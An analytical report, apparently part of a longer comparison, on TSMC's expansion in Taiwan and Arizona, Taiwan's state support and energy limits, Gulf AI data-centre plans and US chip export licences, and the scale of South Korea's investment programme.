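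TSMC's main risk is building too much. Customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, and several may be counting on winning the same business. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC makes its own estimates and has sent teams to check whether American data centres are on schedule and have enough power. These checks should identify orders for chips that would sit in a warehouse next year, but they can't show whether the data centres will earn enough for their owners to keep ordering in 2030, when some of the plants TSMC is now planning will have just opened.

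### Plants in Taiwan and abroad

TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. About 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of the spending is probably lower because building in the United States costs more, but TSMC doesn't publish a yearly split.

TSMC's new plants in Taiwan will make most of its newest chips. The company began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, at Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south, and expects to more than double its yearly capacity for them in 2027. It is also adding two 3-nanometre fabs in the southern city of Tainan, one due to start production in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has reached its target, so the extra fabs are a sign of strong demand.

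TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona but has published no total for its 13 plants in Taiwan. The Arizona pledge grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion by 2024, and TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. Washington wanted large figures during its tariff negotiations, while Taiwan's government had no such reason to ask for one. A table of headline figures would therefore show TSMC investing far more in the United States than in Taiwan, although most of its new plants will be in Taiwan.

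| Arizona fab | Process | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | In production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and A16 | Machines due to arrive from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre and A16 | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth | More advanced, possibly A14 | Construction began on 4 December, with no public production date |

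A16 is an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, and A14 is the next full generation. Several of these dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), which also found that the first fab was contributing to profits. The full plan is for at least six logic fabs, and possibly more than ten, as well as packaging plants and a research centre, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

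The $265 billion equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Analysts asked Wei twice in July when the company would spend the latest $100 billion, and he said it would depend on the market and customer demand. Most of the pledged money has therefore only been announced. Spending the $265 billion evenly over ten years would take $26.5 billion a year, a little over 40% of TSMC's 2026 budget.

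In 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. That estimate predates the latest $100 billion, which should raise the share unless capacity in Taiwan grows just as fast. In January 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, gave a forecast for a broader category, 5-nanometre and more advanced chips. He expected Taiwan to have 85% of the combined Taiwanese and American capacity in 2030 and 80% in 2036.

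TSMC expects its newer foreign fabs to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin over the next few years, up from nearly two in 2026. At the third quarter's level of sales, that would reduce its gross profit by $5.6 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Arizona is also short of construction workers, as TechNews' *台積電加碼投資美國，看好 AI 晶片強勁需求持續數年* (2026) noted.

TSMC may expand further in the United States. It has sent a team to assess sites in Texas, and it is discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant there. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any plant it used. TSMC's second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is due to start production in 2028.

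### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan's government requires TSMC's foreign plants to use older processes than its plants at home. In April 2025 the premier, Cho Jung-tai, said the gap had to be one generation, but by the end of that year science officials were saying two generations.

TSMC's second Arizona fab will make 3-nanometre chips in 2027, when Taiwan will be making 2-nanometre ones. Arizona will then be one generation behind, or two if officials count A16 as a separate generation.

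The rule could matter more for A14, which TSMC plans to produce in the new part of its Phoenix site, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC expects to start volume production of A14 in Taiwan in 2028. Its last few generations have come about three years apart, so a one-generation rule would allow A14 in Arizona from about 2031 and a two-generation rule from about 2034. If officials count smaller improvements as generations, the rule could allow it sooner.

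So far the rule has probably made little difference. Arizona will start making 3-nanometre chips nearly five years after Taiwan did, a longer delay than a one-generation rule would require. TSMC has its own reasons to start new processes in Taiwan, where its research engineers can work with the factory staff to fix faults. The rule would constrain TSMC if Washington or large customers insisted on getting the newest chips from Arizona as soon as they were made in Taiwan.

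### What the state contributes

The state helped create TSMC. A government research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and the government put up nearly half of TSMC's capital in 1987. It still owns about 6.4% through its National Development Fund. TSMC is paying dividends of NT$24 a share in 2026, so the fund should receive about NT$40 billion ($1.2 billion). That is more than the government planned to spend that year on its main AI program.

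That program is the Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects, which the government presented in 2025. It covers robots, quantum computing and silicon photonics (sending data between chips as light), along with computing centres, training and venture capital. An older program supports chip design and the use of chips in other industries. In both cases the public money is much smaller than the targets that often appear beside it:

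| Program | Public money | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects | A little over NT$30 billion ($0.9 billion) proposed for 2026 | NT$15 trillion ($472 billion) of economic output and 500,000 jobs by 2040 |
| Chip-based industrial innovation program, 2024 to 2033 | NT$300 billion ($9.4 billion) planned over ten years | 40% of the world market for chip design and 80% of the most advanced chipmaking by 2033 |

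The NT$15 trillion is about half of South Korea's $880 billion, but it is a hoped-for value of goods and services, not planned investment. Taiwan's parliament, which opposition parties control, must approve the smaller amounts each year, and it had not passed the 2026 budget when the year began. The chip program also started slowly, with NT$12 billion in 2024 compared with a planned average of NT$30 billion a year.

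If the two programs don't overlap, their planned spending totals about NT$60 billion ($1.9 billion) a year, an amount TSMC invests in eleven days.

Tax credits are probably worth more to TSMC. From 2023 to 2029, large companies that do enough research in Taiwan can deduct 25% of their spending on advanced research from their tax bill, along with 5% of the cost of machines for advanced processes. If $6 billion of research and $30 billion of machines qualified in one year, each credit would be worth $1.5 billion, or $3 billion in total. South Korea's 20% credit on the same machines would be worth $6 billion and the American 35% credit $10.5 billion, so Taiwan is much less generous towards new factories. It doesn't need to offer as much because TSMC already has strong reasons to build there.

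The state's computing centres are small. The one it opened in Tainan in December 2025 has a capacity of about 15 megawatts, while the first phase of South Korea's data centres would have 560 times that. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn is building a 27-megawatt centre with Nvidia for about $1.4 billion.

The state's most useful help may be land, water and power, though their value is hard to estimate. The government prepares land in its science parks, with roads and water treatment, and leases it to chipmakers. The state power company, Taipower, kept electricity prices below its costs after fuel prices jumped in 2022, and by the end of 2024 it had accumulated losses of more than NT$400 billion. Households and other industries also benefited from the low prices, so only part of that support went to chipmakers. When an analyst mentioned Washington's support for Intel, Wei replied that TSMC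 had government support as well, "although we don't announce it".

### Electricity, water, land and workers

TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity, and S&P Global has projected that its share could reach 24% by 2030. More advanced chips need more power to make, partly because each extreme-ultraviolet machine draws about a megawatt.

Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the south, in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting the plant, but the measure failed because the yes votes fell short of the number required. The government later accepted Taipower's finding that a restart was feasible, and Taipower planned to send a detailed proposal to the nuclear regulator in March 2026. Officials expected the safety inspections to take at least 18 months, so the plant is unlikely to restart before late 2027. Its two reactors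 could supply about 1.9 GW, less than 5% of Taiwan's peak demand.

Taiwan generates more than four-fifths of its electricity from gas and coal, nearly all of which it imports. It stores only about eleven days' supply of gas, so a Chinese blockade could stop its fabs without damaging any of them. Nuclear fuel lasts much longer, and for the chip industry this may be a better reason to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant than the power it would add.

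The shortage of power already limits data centres. In 2024 Taipower stopped approving new ones above five megawatts in the north, where demand for electricity exceeds local supply. The first phase of South Korea's program, at 8.4 GW, would take about a fifth of Taiwan's present peak supply. Taiwan seems to have accepted that making chips for other countries' data centres is a more valuable use of scarce electricity than running its own.

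Water is less of a problem in most years. During the 2021 drought, however, TSMC hired tanker trucks and the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to keep factories and homes supplied. Since then, the state and TSMC have built plants that recycle wastewater for the fabs.

Taiwan is mountainous and has little flat land, and residents can block its use. In 2023 TSMC gave up a site at Longtan, in the north, after residents protested against losing their land. The supply of workers will also shrink, because Taiwan recorded only about 108,000 births in 2025, around a third as many as in 2000. These limits give TSMC a reason to build abroad even without pressure from Washington.

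### Do foreign plants make Taiwan less safe?

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Many Taiwanese think their chip industry acts as a "silicon shield". On this view, the United States would defend the island because it needs the chips, and China would hesitate to attack because it would lose access to them.

Opposition politicians and other critics argue that every advanced fab in Arizona weakens the shield, because the United States will have less reason to risk a war once it can make enough of its own chips. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has added to this worry. He has called for the United States to make half of the chips it needs, and in January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain there. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

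President Lai Ching-te's government disagrees, arguing that investment in Arizona gives American companies, workers and politicians a stake in good relations with Taiwan, and that refusing to build there would have brought higher tariffs and resentment. Lutnick has argued that the United States could defend Taiwan better if it did not depend on the island for almost all its advanced chips. An American president who feared losing that supply might be more willing to give in to China.

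The critics are right that dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the island influence, but the Arizona plants will reduce that dependence only slowly. On the economy minister's estimate, Taiwan would still have four-fifths of the combined capacity in 2036, and the American fabs will rely on research done in Hsinchu. It is also unclear how much chips affect American policy. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was a small company, because it had other reasons to want the island out of Chinese hands. The threat to Taiwan from the Arizona plants therefore looks smaller than the critics' warnings or Lutnick's ambitions suggest, at least for the next ten years.

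### How Taiwan's position differs from South Korea's

TSMC's foundry business is steadier than the memory business that pays for South Korea's plan. A customer designs a logic chip for one company's process, and Wei says that choosing a process, testing it and preparing the factory takes about five years. Customers can switch between memory makers much more easily, so memory makers can earn more than TSMC in a shortage but see prices fall faster in a glut.

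TSMC could still suffer badly if AI companies cut their spending, because high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter. But TSMC can delay plants one at a time, and Taiwan's government has not promised voters a new industrial region by a fixed date.

Taiwan can also add fabs to science parks that already have suppliers, engineers and utilities nearby. TSMC decided in 2026 to build its newest 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and expects production to start in the first half of 2028. South Korea's government hopes for the first chips from the country's southwest in June 2030, but it must first move an air base.

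TSMC's site in Kaohsiung is a closer comparison with Gwangju. It was an oil refinery until 2015, and the soil was polluted. TSMC announced the project in November 2021 and was making 2-nanometre chips there about four years later. At the same pace, Gwangju would start production in the summer of 2030, almost exactly when Seoul wants it. But the refinery had been closed for six years and the clean-up was well under way when TSMC chose the site, while the air force does not plan to leave the Gwangju site until mid-2028.

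## The Gulf states: oil wealth, imported chips and data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan to buy AI chips from American companies, run them in their own data centres and rent out the computing power. The UAE is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach 5 GW, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, aims to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. Neither country makes AI chips, so both need US permission to buy them. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi were due in 2026, but by mid-November there was no public sign that they were running. Iran attacked several data centres in the region during the year, and the UAE is now reconsidering where to build most of the campus.

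The Gulf has no single headline figure like South Korea's $880 billion. Wang's *Iran conflict threatens Gulf data center boom as attacks mount* gives an expected total of more than $300 billion for data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure, most of it announced rather than committed. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 GW, about the size of the first phase of South Korea's data centres.

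### How the business works

A state fund or a company close to the ruling family provides land, power and part of the money. A developer constructs the buildings, and either a Gulf company or an American cloud company installs the chips. AI developers, ministries and businesses then pay for computing time. The owner makes a profit only if these payments cover the cost of the chips before they become outdated.

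Cheap energy gives the Gulf only a small cost advantage. A gigawatt of servers running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. If electricity cost three cents less per kilowatt-hour than in a rival location, the owner would save about $260 million a year, or 3% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre. The Gulf's bigger advantages are probably speed and investors willing to wait longer for returns. A Gulf government can quickly assign land and a power station to a project, while American developers may wait years for a grid connection.

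Almost none of the money goes to building chip factories in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala is the main shareholder of GlobalFoundries, a foundry that makes older types of logic chip, but the company's factories are in the United States, Europe and Singapore. Its latest expansion is to run two plants under a $21 billion deal between the United States and Japan, according to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

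### The Abu Dhabi campus

The U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company.

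The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The reported cost is $30 billion, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion, including chips. At that price the full 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, though later phases could use different hardware and may not go ahead as planned.

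The schedule for the first 200 megawatts has slipped slightly. In December 2025, G42 expected to finish in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). By September, Khazna was promising the fourth quarter, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues).

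On 18 November Epoch AI listed no capacity in operation at the site and projected that two 100-megawatt buildings would be running in December. But its latest satellite image was a year old, so the listing is weak evidence that none was running. Epoch AI also noted that a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was more than a year late.

Once running, the first 200 megawatts would have the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100s. That is roughly three times as much as Huawei's site at Horinger in China, for only slightly more electricity. The difference shows how much the UAE gains from access to American chips.

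The full gigawatt should take longer. In October 2025, G42 expected to complete it in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's central estimate is January 2028, but Epoch hadn't seen work begin beyond the first two buildings.

OpenAI's commitment to the site is not entirely clear. Fattah and colleagues reported that the company had pulled back from other Stargate projects abroad and the Abu Dhabi campus had reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI says it is making good progress there. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn on energy, investment and public services.

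### Emirati money in the United States

The UAE is also putting a lot of money into the United States. In return for access to advanced chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 has also promised to match in the United States what it builds at home. At Epoch AI's price, matching the first 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion, on top of the $7.6 billion in Abu Dhabi. The American data centres would earn rent too, so the second sum is an investment rather than a fee for access to chips.

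G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported that G42's cloud business, Core42, has taken 20 megawatts in a converted office building in Minneapolis. The Abu Dhabi campus would give G42 more capacity in the UAE than in the United States, unless the company keeps expanding in America.

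MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology fund that helped found the American Stargate project, makes most of the best-known investments. It has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2026 it raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever. Some of that probably comes from other investors, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as Emirati money.

MGX's largest deals don't always pay for new computing capacity. In October 2025 it agreed with the asset manager BlackRock and other partners to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, for about $40 billion. Most of that money goes to Aligned's previous owners.

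OpenAI's relationship with Abu Dhabi is partly circular. Lee reported that Gulf funds were discussing a share in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI could spend part of that money renting computing power from G42. This spending would appear as foreign demand for the campus, even though some of the money had come from Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Abu Dhabi could lose a tenant and the value of its shares at the same time.

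The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy, manufacturing and other industries as well as AI.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, is younger and has less capacity under construction. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's roughly $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW in the longer term. An earlier state initiative, Project Transcendence, had a headline figure of $100 billion, according to Constellation Research's *For Middle East AI infrastructure, war is a risk factor*. It shared some infrastructure and partners with Humain's plans.

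At Epoch AI's typical price, 1.9 GW would cost about $84 billion with the computing hardware or $27 billion without it. The larger sum is more than 9% of the PIF's assets, many of which are stakes in companies and half-built projects that would be hard to sell. Humain therefore needs partners to bring their own chips, or investors and lenders to help pay for them.

So far it has attracted more promises than capacity:

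- xAI. Humain invested $3 billion in the company and the two planned 500 megawatts of data centres together, according to DevStyler, which cited Reuters. That would be about a quarter of the 2030 target. SpaceX has since taken over xAI.
- Amazon. The company will offer up to 50 megawatts in a new Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, under 3% of Humain's target. It also plans to invest $5.3 billion in the kingdom, DIGITIMES reported.
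- Google. Its cloud business and the PIF planned a joint venture of $10 billion.
- Microsoft. In September it confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026.

Humain says it secured more than $15 billion in planned investments at a Saudi technology conference in early September (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund*). These were mostly plans, and the total can't simply be added to the partnerships announced earlier.

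The $2.5 billion fund is a better guide to how Humain expects to build. Humain wants local and global investors to put money into 250 megawatts of data centres it is developing with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. The fund works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, less than the $14 billion that Epoch AI gives for a building without servers. The fund will probably pay for part of the construction, with loans covering the rest and tenants supplying much of the computing hardware. The project could later grow to 1 gigawatt.

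Humain is seeking outside money at a time when its owner, the PIF, has told its companies to restrain capital spending. The PIF has also scaled back its "giga-projects", the large property developments meant to transform the kingdom, and disclosed in August 2025 that it had reduced their value by $8 billion. The fund still favours AI, and cancelling property projects could free some cash for data centres. But Humain has to compete with other projects for a smaller capital budget.

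Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Market conditions have been poor, and other Saudi companies have postponed their listings since the war with Iran began. But the Saudi government can still borrow. Its international bond sale in early September raised $3.25 billion and attracted about $16.5 billion in orders.

### Qatar and Kuwait

Qatar's data centres are much smaller. Syntys, owned by the telecoms company Ooredoo, aims for 120 megawatts by 2030, and another company, Meeza, has just finished a 4-megawatt expansion for a hyperscaler, according to Fortune (2026). But in December 2025 Qai, the AI company of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield for projects in Qatar and abroad.

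Qatar has also lost much of the income that would pay for such projects. Its exports of liquefied natural gas fell from about 20 million tonnes a quarter in 2025 to less than 2 million in the second quarter of 2026 because tankers could not safely pass the Strait of Hormuz. Its budget deficit reached $5.8 billion that quarter, double the first quarter's. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil around the strait, but Qatar has no other route for its gas.

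Kuwait has invested mainly abroad. Its sovereign wealth fund joined the investment partnership of BlackRock, MGX and Microsoft that agreed to buy Aligned, so the fund could make money from American data centres even if Kuwait builds few of its own.

### American export licences

The United States has allowed more chip sales to the Gulf since 2025, but in stages and with conditions.

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden administration rule that would have capped how many advanced chips the UAE could buy. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff said in a critical report that the change let the country receive three or four times as many chips as before. American companies still needed licences to ship chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and getting them took months.

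| Date | Permission or delivery |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The United States approves more Nvidia chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain each get approval for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips |
| December 2025 | Humain receives its first shipment |
| May 2026 | The UAE's ambassador announces its first batch |
| July 2026 | A new rule lets the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies receive chips there without a licence |
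| April 2027 | G42's and Core42's approval expires unless the United States renews it |

Microsoft's licence probably covered fewer than 8,000 Nvidia GB300s, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company could ship more than 60,000 chips, including GB300s. Microsoft had counted the chips as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, a model from 2020, and one GB300 is equivalent to about eight A100s.

Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that the November approvals covered computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s for each company. That many chips would fill only about 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need around 100,000 such chips, and Humain's 1.9 gigawatts would need nearly a million.

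Humain has said it hopes to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States. Its November 2025 approval covered about 6% of that number. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that G42 and Humain both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Arabian Business covered Humain's first delivery a few weeks later. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quoted UAE ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba as saying more were on the way. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE said how many chips had been delivered.

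#### The July 2026 rule

The new rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain still needs licences. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the approved American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The government's approval does not cover Emirati state-owned companies. A sale is exempt from licensing only if the buyer and all end users of the chips are approved, and the usual bans on dangerous uses still apply.

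G42 and Core42 must become "US companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule doesn't define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web. A sale could secure the supply of chips, but the UAE would give up control of the company it built to become an AI power.

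OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no such deadline. If G42 lost its approval, the two American companies could probably still bring in their own chips for Stargate UAE. But Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips there, so the partners might have to rearrange their contracts.

American critics fear that Chinese companies could rent computing power from G42 even if they can't buy the chips, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. The risk is real because customers can train models remotely, but it also depends on how closely G42 checks them.

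G42 removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that G42 now runs a security system for its American chips and that the US government acknowledged its progress in March. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some criticism of the new rule inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen security. Otaiba has said the UAE is "all in on American tech". These assurances are more convincing than a promise alone because Washington can stop the next chip shipment.

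Critics also object to the Commerce Department's plan to "favorably review" licence applications from MGX. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the rule and called on the commerce secretary to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Critics have good reason to ask whether MGX received favourable treatment in return for the payment, but the payment doesn't prove this, and the UAE's importance as a military partner could also explain the treatment.

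### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. On 2 March drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, TechRound reported. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles. Amazon's cloud service in the region was still disrupted in September.

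Cloud companies divide a region into several groups of data centres so that customers can keep working if one group fails. This protects against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can strike several groups at once. Some customers will probably keep copies of their data outside the Gulf from now on, which raises their costs and makes a Gulf location less attractive.

In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target during the war. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus plan, The Straits Times reported. The first phase would continue with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said the work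 was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

Splitting the campus into separate sites would make it harder to destroy, but each site would need its own power connection, cooling and security. The sites would also be better suited to running finished AI models than to training the largest new ones.

Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that security features such as perimeter walls and server protection could add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. For a one-gigawatt building without servers, which Epoch AI puts at $14 billion, that would be $700 million to $980 million. Air defences and tunnels would cost more.

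Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners also have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. At a hypothetical premium of 1%, insuring the first 200 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimated value would cost $76 million a year. That is affordable, but lenders may refuse to finance a project if its owner can't get enough cover. A Gulf government could solve this by guaranteeing the loans, but the state would then bear the loss if a missile hit.

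The war has affected construction unevenly. Pure Data Center Group temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web, while Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand or confidence. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is only about three months behind its earlier target, and the war may not be the reason. An adviser to regional data-centre companies told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but some foreign ones preferred to wait. Longer-term projects are therefore more exposed than buildings already under construction.

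### Will it replace oil income?

Both governments want income that will last when the world uses less oil. The UAE also wants its ministries and companies to use AI more widely. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents in half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years. A third aim is close technology ties with Washington, though the war has shown that hosting American forces and companies can make the country a target.

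G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services and says the planned infrastructure could reach four billion people. That is roughly the number who could connect to it, not the number of expected customers. G42 named no overseas buyers and gave no revenue forecast when it announced the campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

Even a successful campus would replace only a small part of the UAE's oil income. If it rented out all 5 GW at 20% above Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost, the profit would be about $8.5 billion a year, while the country's oil exports bring in around $100 billion in a normal year. The shares that Abu Dhabi's funds own in AI companies could earn more than the campus, but those returns don't depend on having a data centre in the UAE.

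Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, has warned that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Demand from local governments and banks is safer, because some data must by law stay in the country. But a population of about 11 million can hardly use 5 GW of data-centre capacity by itself.

Power could also become a constraint. At full size, the campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, produces about that much. G42 plans to combine nuclear power with solar and gas. Summer temperatures above 45°C increase the energy needed for cooling, and cooling systems that evaporate water would need desalinated water. Modern servers can use sealed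 liquid cooling that consumes little water, but its outdoor equipment still has to release heat into hot air.

The Gulf also relies on foreign engineers. The UAE offers skilled workers ten-year residence visas and founded a university for AI in 2019. These policies should be enough to staff the data centres, because a finished site needs few workers relative to its cost. For the same reason, Humain won't create many jobs for young Saudis unless the computing power also attracts companies that develop and sell AI products in the kingdom.

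## How large the programs are on the same scale

South Korea has the largest headline figure of the six, but American companies spend about eight times as much a year. Taiwan spends the most relative to the size of its economy, because TSMC alone invests the equivalent of about 6% of the island's output.

The table uses exchange rates from around the end of June 2026, when South Korea announced its plan: 1,534 won, 6.79 yuan, 160 yen and 31.8 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. The United States and Taiwan have no national total, so the US row shows what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, and Taiwan's row shows what TSMC expects to spend that year. Japan's row includes data centres as well as AI and chips, because the Korean total includes data centres. A dash means there is no reliable comparable figure.

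| Program | Headline figure | Years | Average per year | Share of one year's output: whole sum / average year | Public money per year, without tax credits | Planned AI data centres | Running data centres of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $880 billion | 10 | $88 billion | 46% / 4.6% | $13.9 billion (proposed for 2027) | 8.4 GW, later 18.4 GW | 2.6 GW |
| United States | $730 billion | 1 | $730 billion | 2.3% / 2.3% | $7.8 billion (factory grants) | – (Stargate alone 10 GW) | about 29 GW |
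| China | $589 billion | 5 | $118 billion | 2.9% / 0.6% | about $5 billion (Big Fund) | – | – |
| Japan | $840 billion | 10 to 15 | $63 billion | 19% / 1.4% | $7.7 billion (2026 budget) | – (SoftBank's two sites 0.45 GW) | – |
| Taiwan | $62 billion | 1 | $62 billion | 6.3% / 6.3% | $1.9 billion | – (Foxconn's site 0.03 GW) | – |
| Gulf states | more than $300 billion | – | – | 13% / – | – | 8 to 10 GW | – |

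The output figures are mostly projections for 2026 by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). IntelliNews' *Taiwan to significantly outpace South Korea by widening GDP per capita margin* (2026) gives the spring projections per person, which imply total output of about $1.93 trillion for South Korea and $0.98 trillion for Taiwan. The other projections date from October 2025. Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026* lists $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.6 trillion for China, and puts Japan just below India's $4.5 trillion. The six Gulf monarchies produced roughly $2.3 trillion a year before the war with Iran.

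Market exchange rates understate the size of China's economy for some purposes. It is $11.2 trillion smaller than the American economy at market rates but $11.7 trillion larger after adjusting for price differences between the two countries, according to StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). The market rate is right for imported chips and machines, but a Chinese company gets more concrete and labour for its money than the table shows.

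### South Korea's share of output

Working in won avoids the need for an exchange rate. South Korea's GDP was about 2,550 trillion won in 2024, the year the June news reports used.

- The whole plan is 1,350 ÷ 2,550 = 0.53, or 53% of one year's output.
- An average year of the plan is 1,350 ÷ 10 = 135 trillion won.
- That average year is 135 ÷ 2,550 = 0.053, or 5.3% of output.

The table's 46% and 4.6% are slightly lower because they use 2026 output, which is larger, and probably also because the IMF assumed a stronger won. Both methods put the plan's total at about half of one year's output, or about 5% a year. The Next Web mistakenly gave that yearly share as the figure for the whole plan.

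Thairath's *South Korea Commits $1.2 Trillion to Build Chip Manufacturing Base* (2026) put the plan at nearly $1.2 trillion, or almost two-thirds of output. The figure seems to combine the 800 trillion won for fabs with the 1,000 trillion won for both phases of the data centres. Together they come to 1,800 trillion won, or $1.17 trillion at the June rate, so the stated share of output is about right for this larger sum.

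The ten-year average of about 5% of output is also misleading, because the government wants the 550 trillion won of data centres by 2029. That would take 157 trillion won a year for three and a half years, more than the average for the entire plan. If the chipmakers spread their 800 trillion won evenly over the decade, at 80 trillion a year, total spending would be 237 trillion won a year, or 9% of output, until the end of 2029, and 80 trillion, or 3%, after that.

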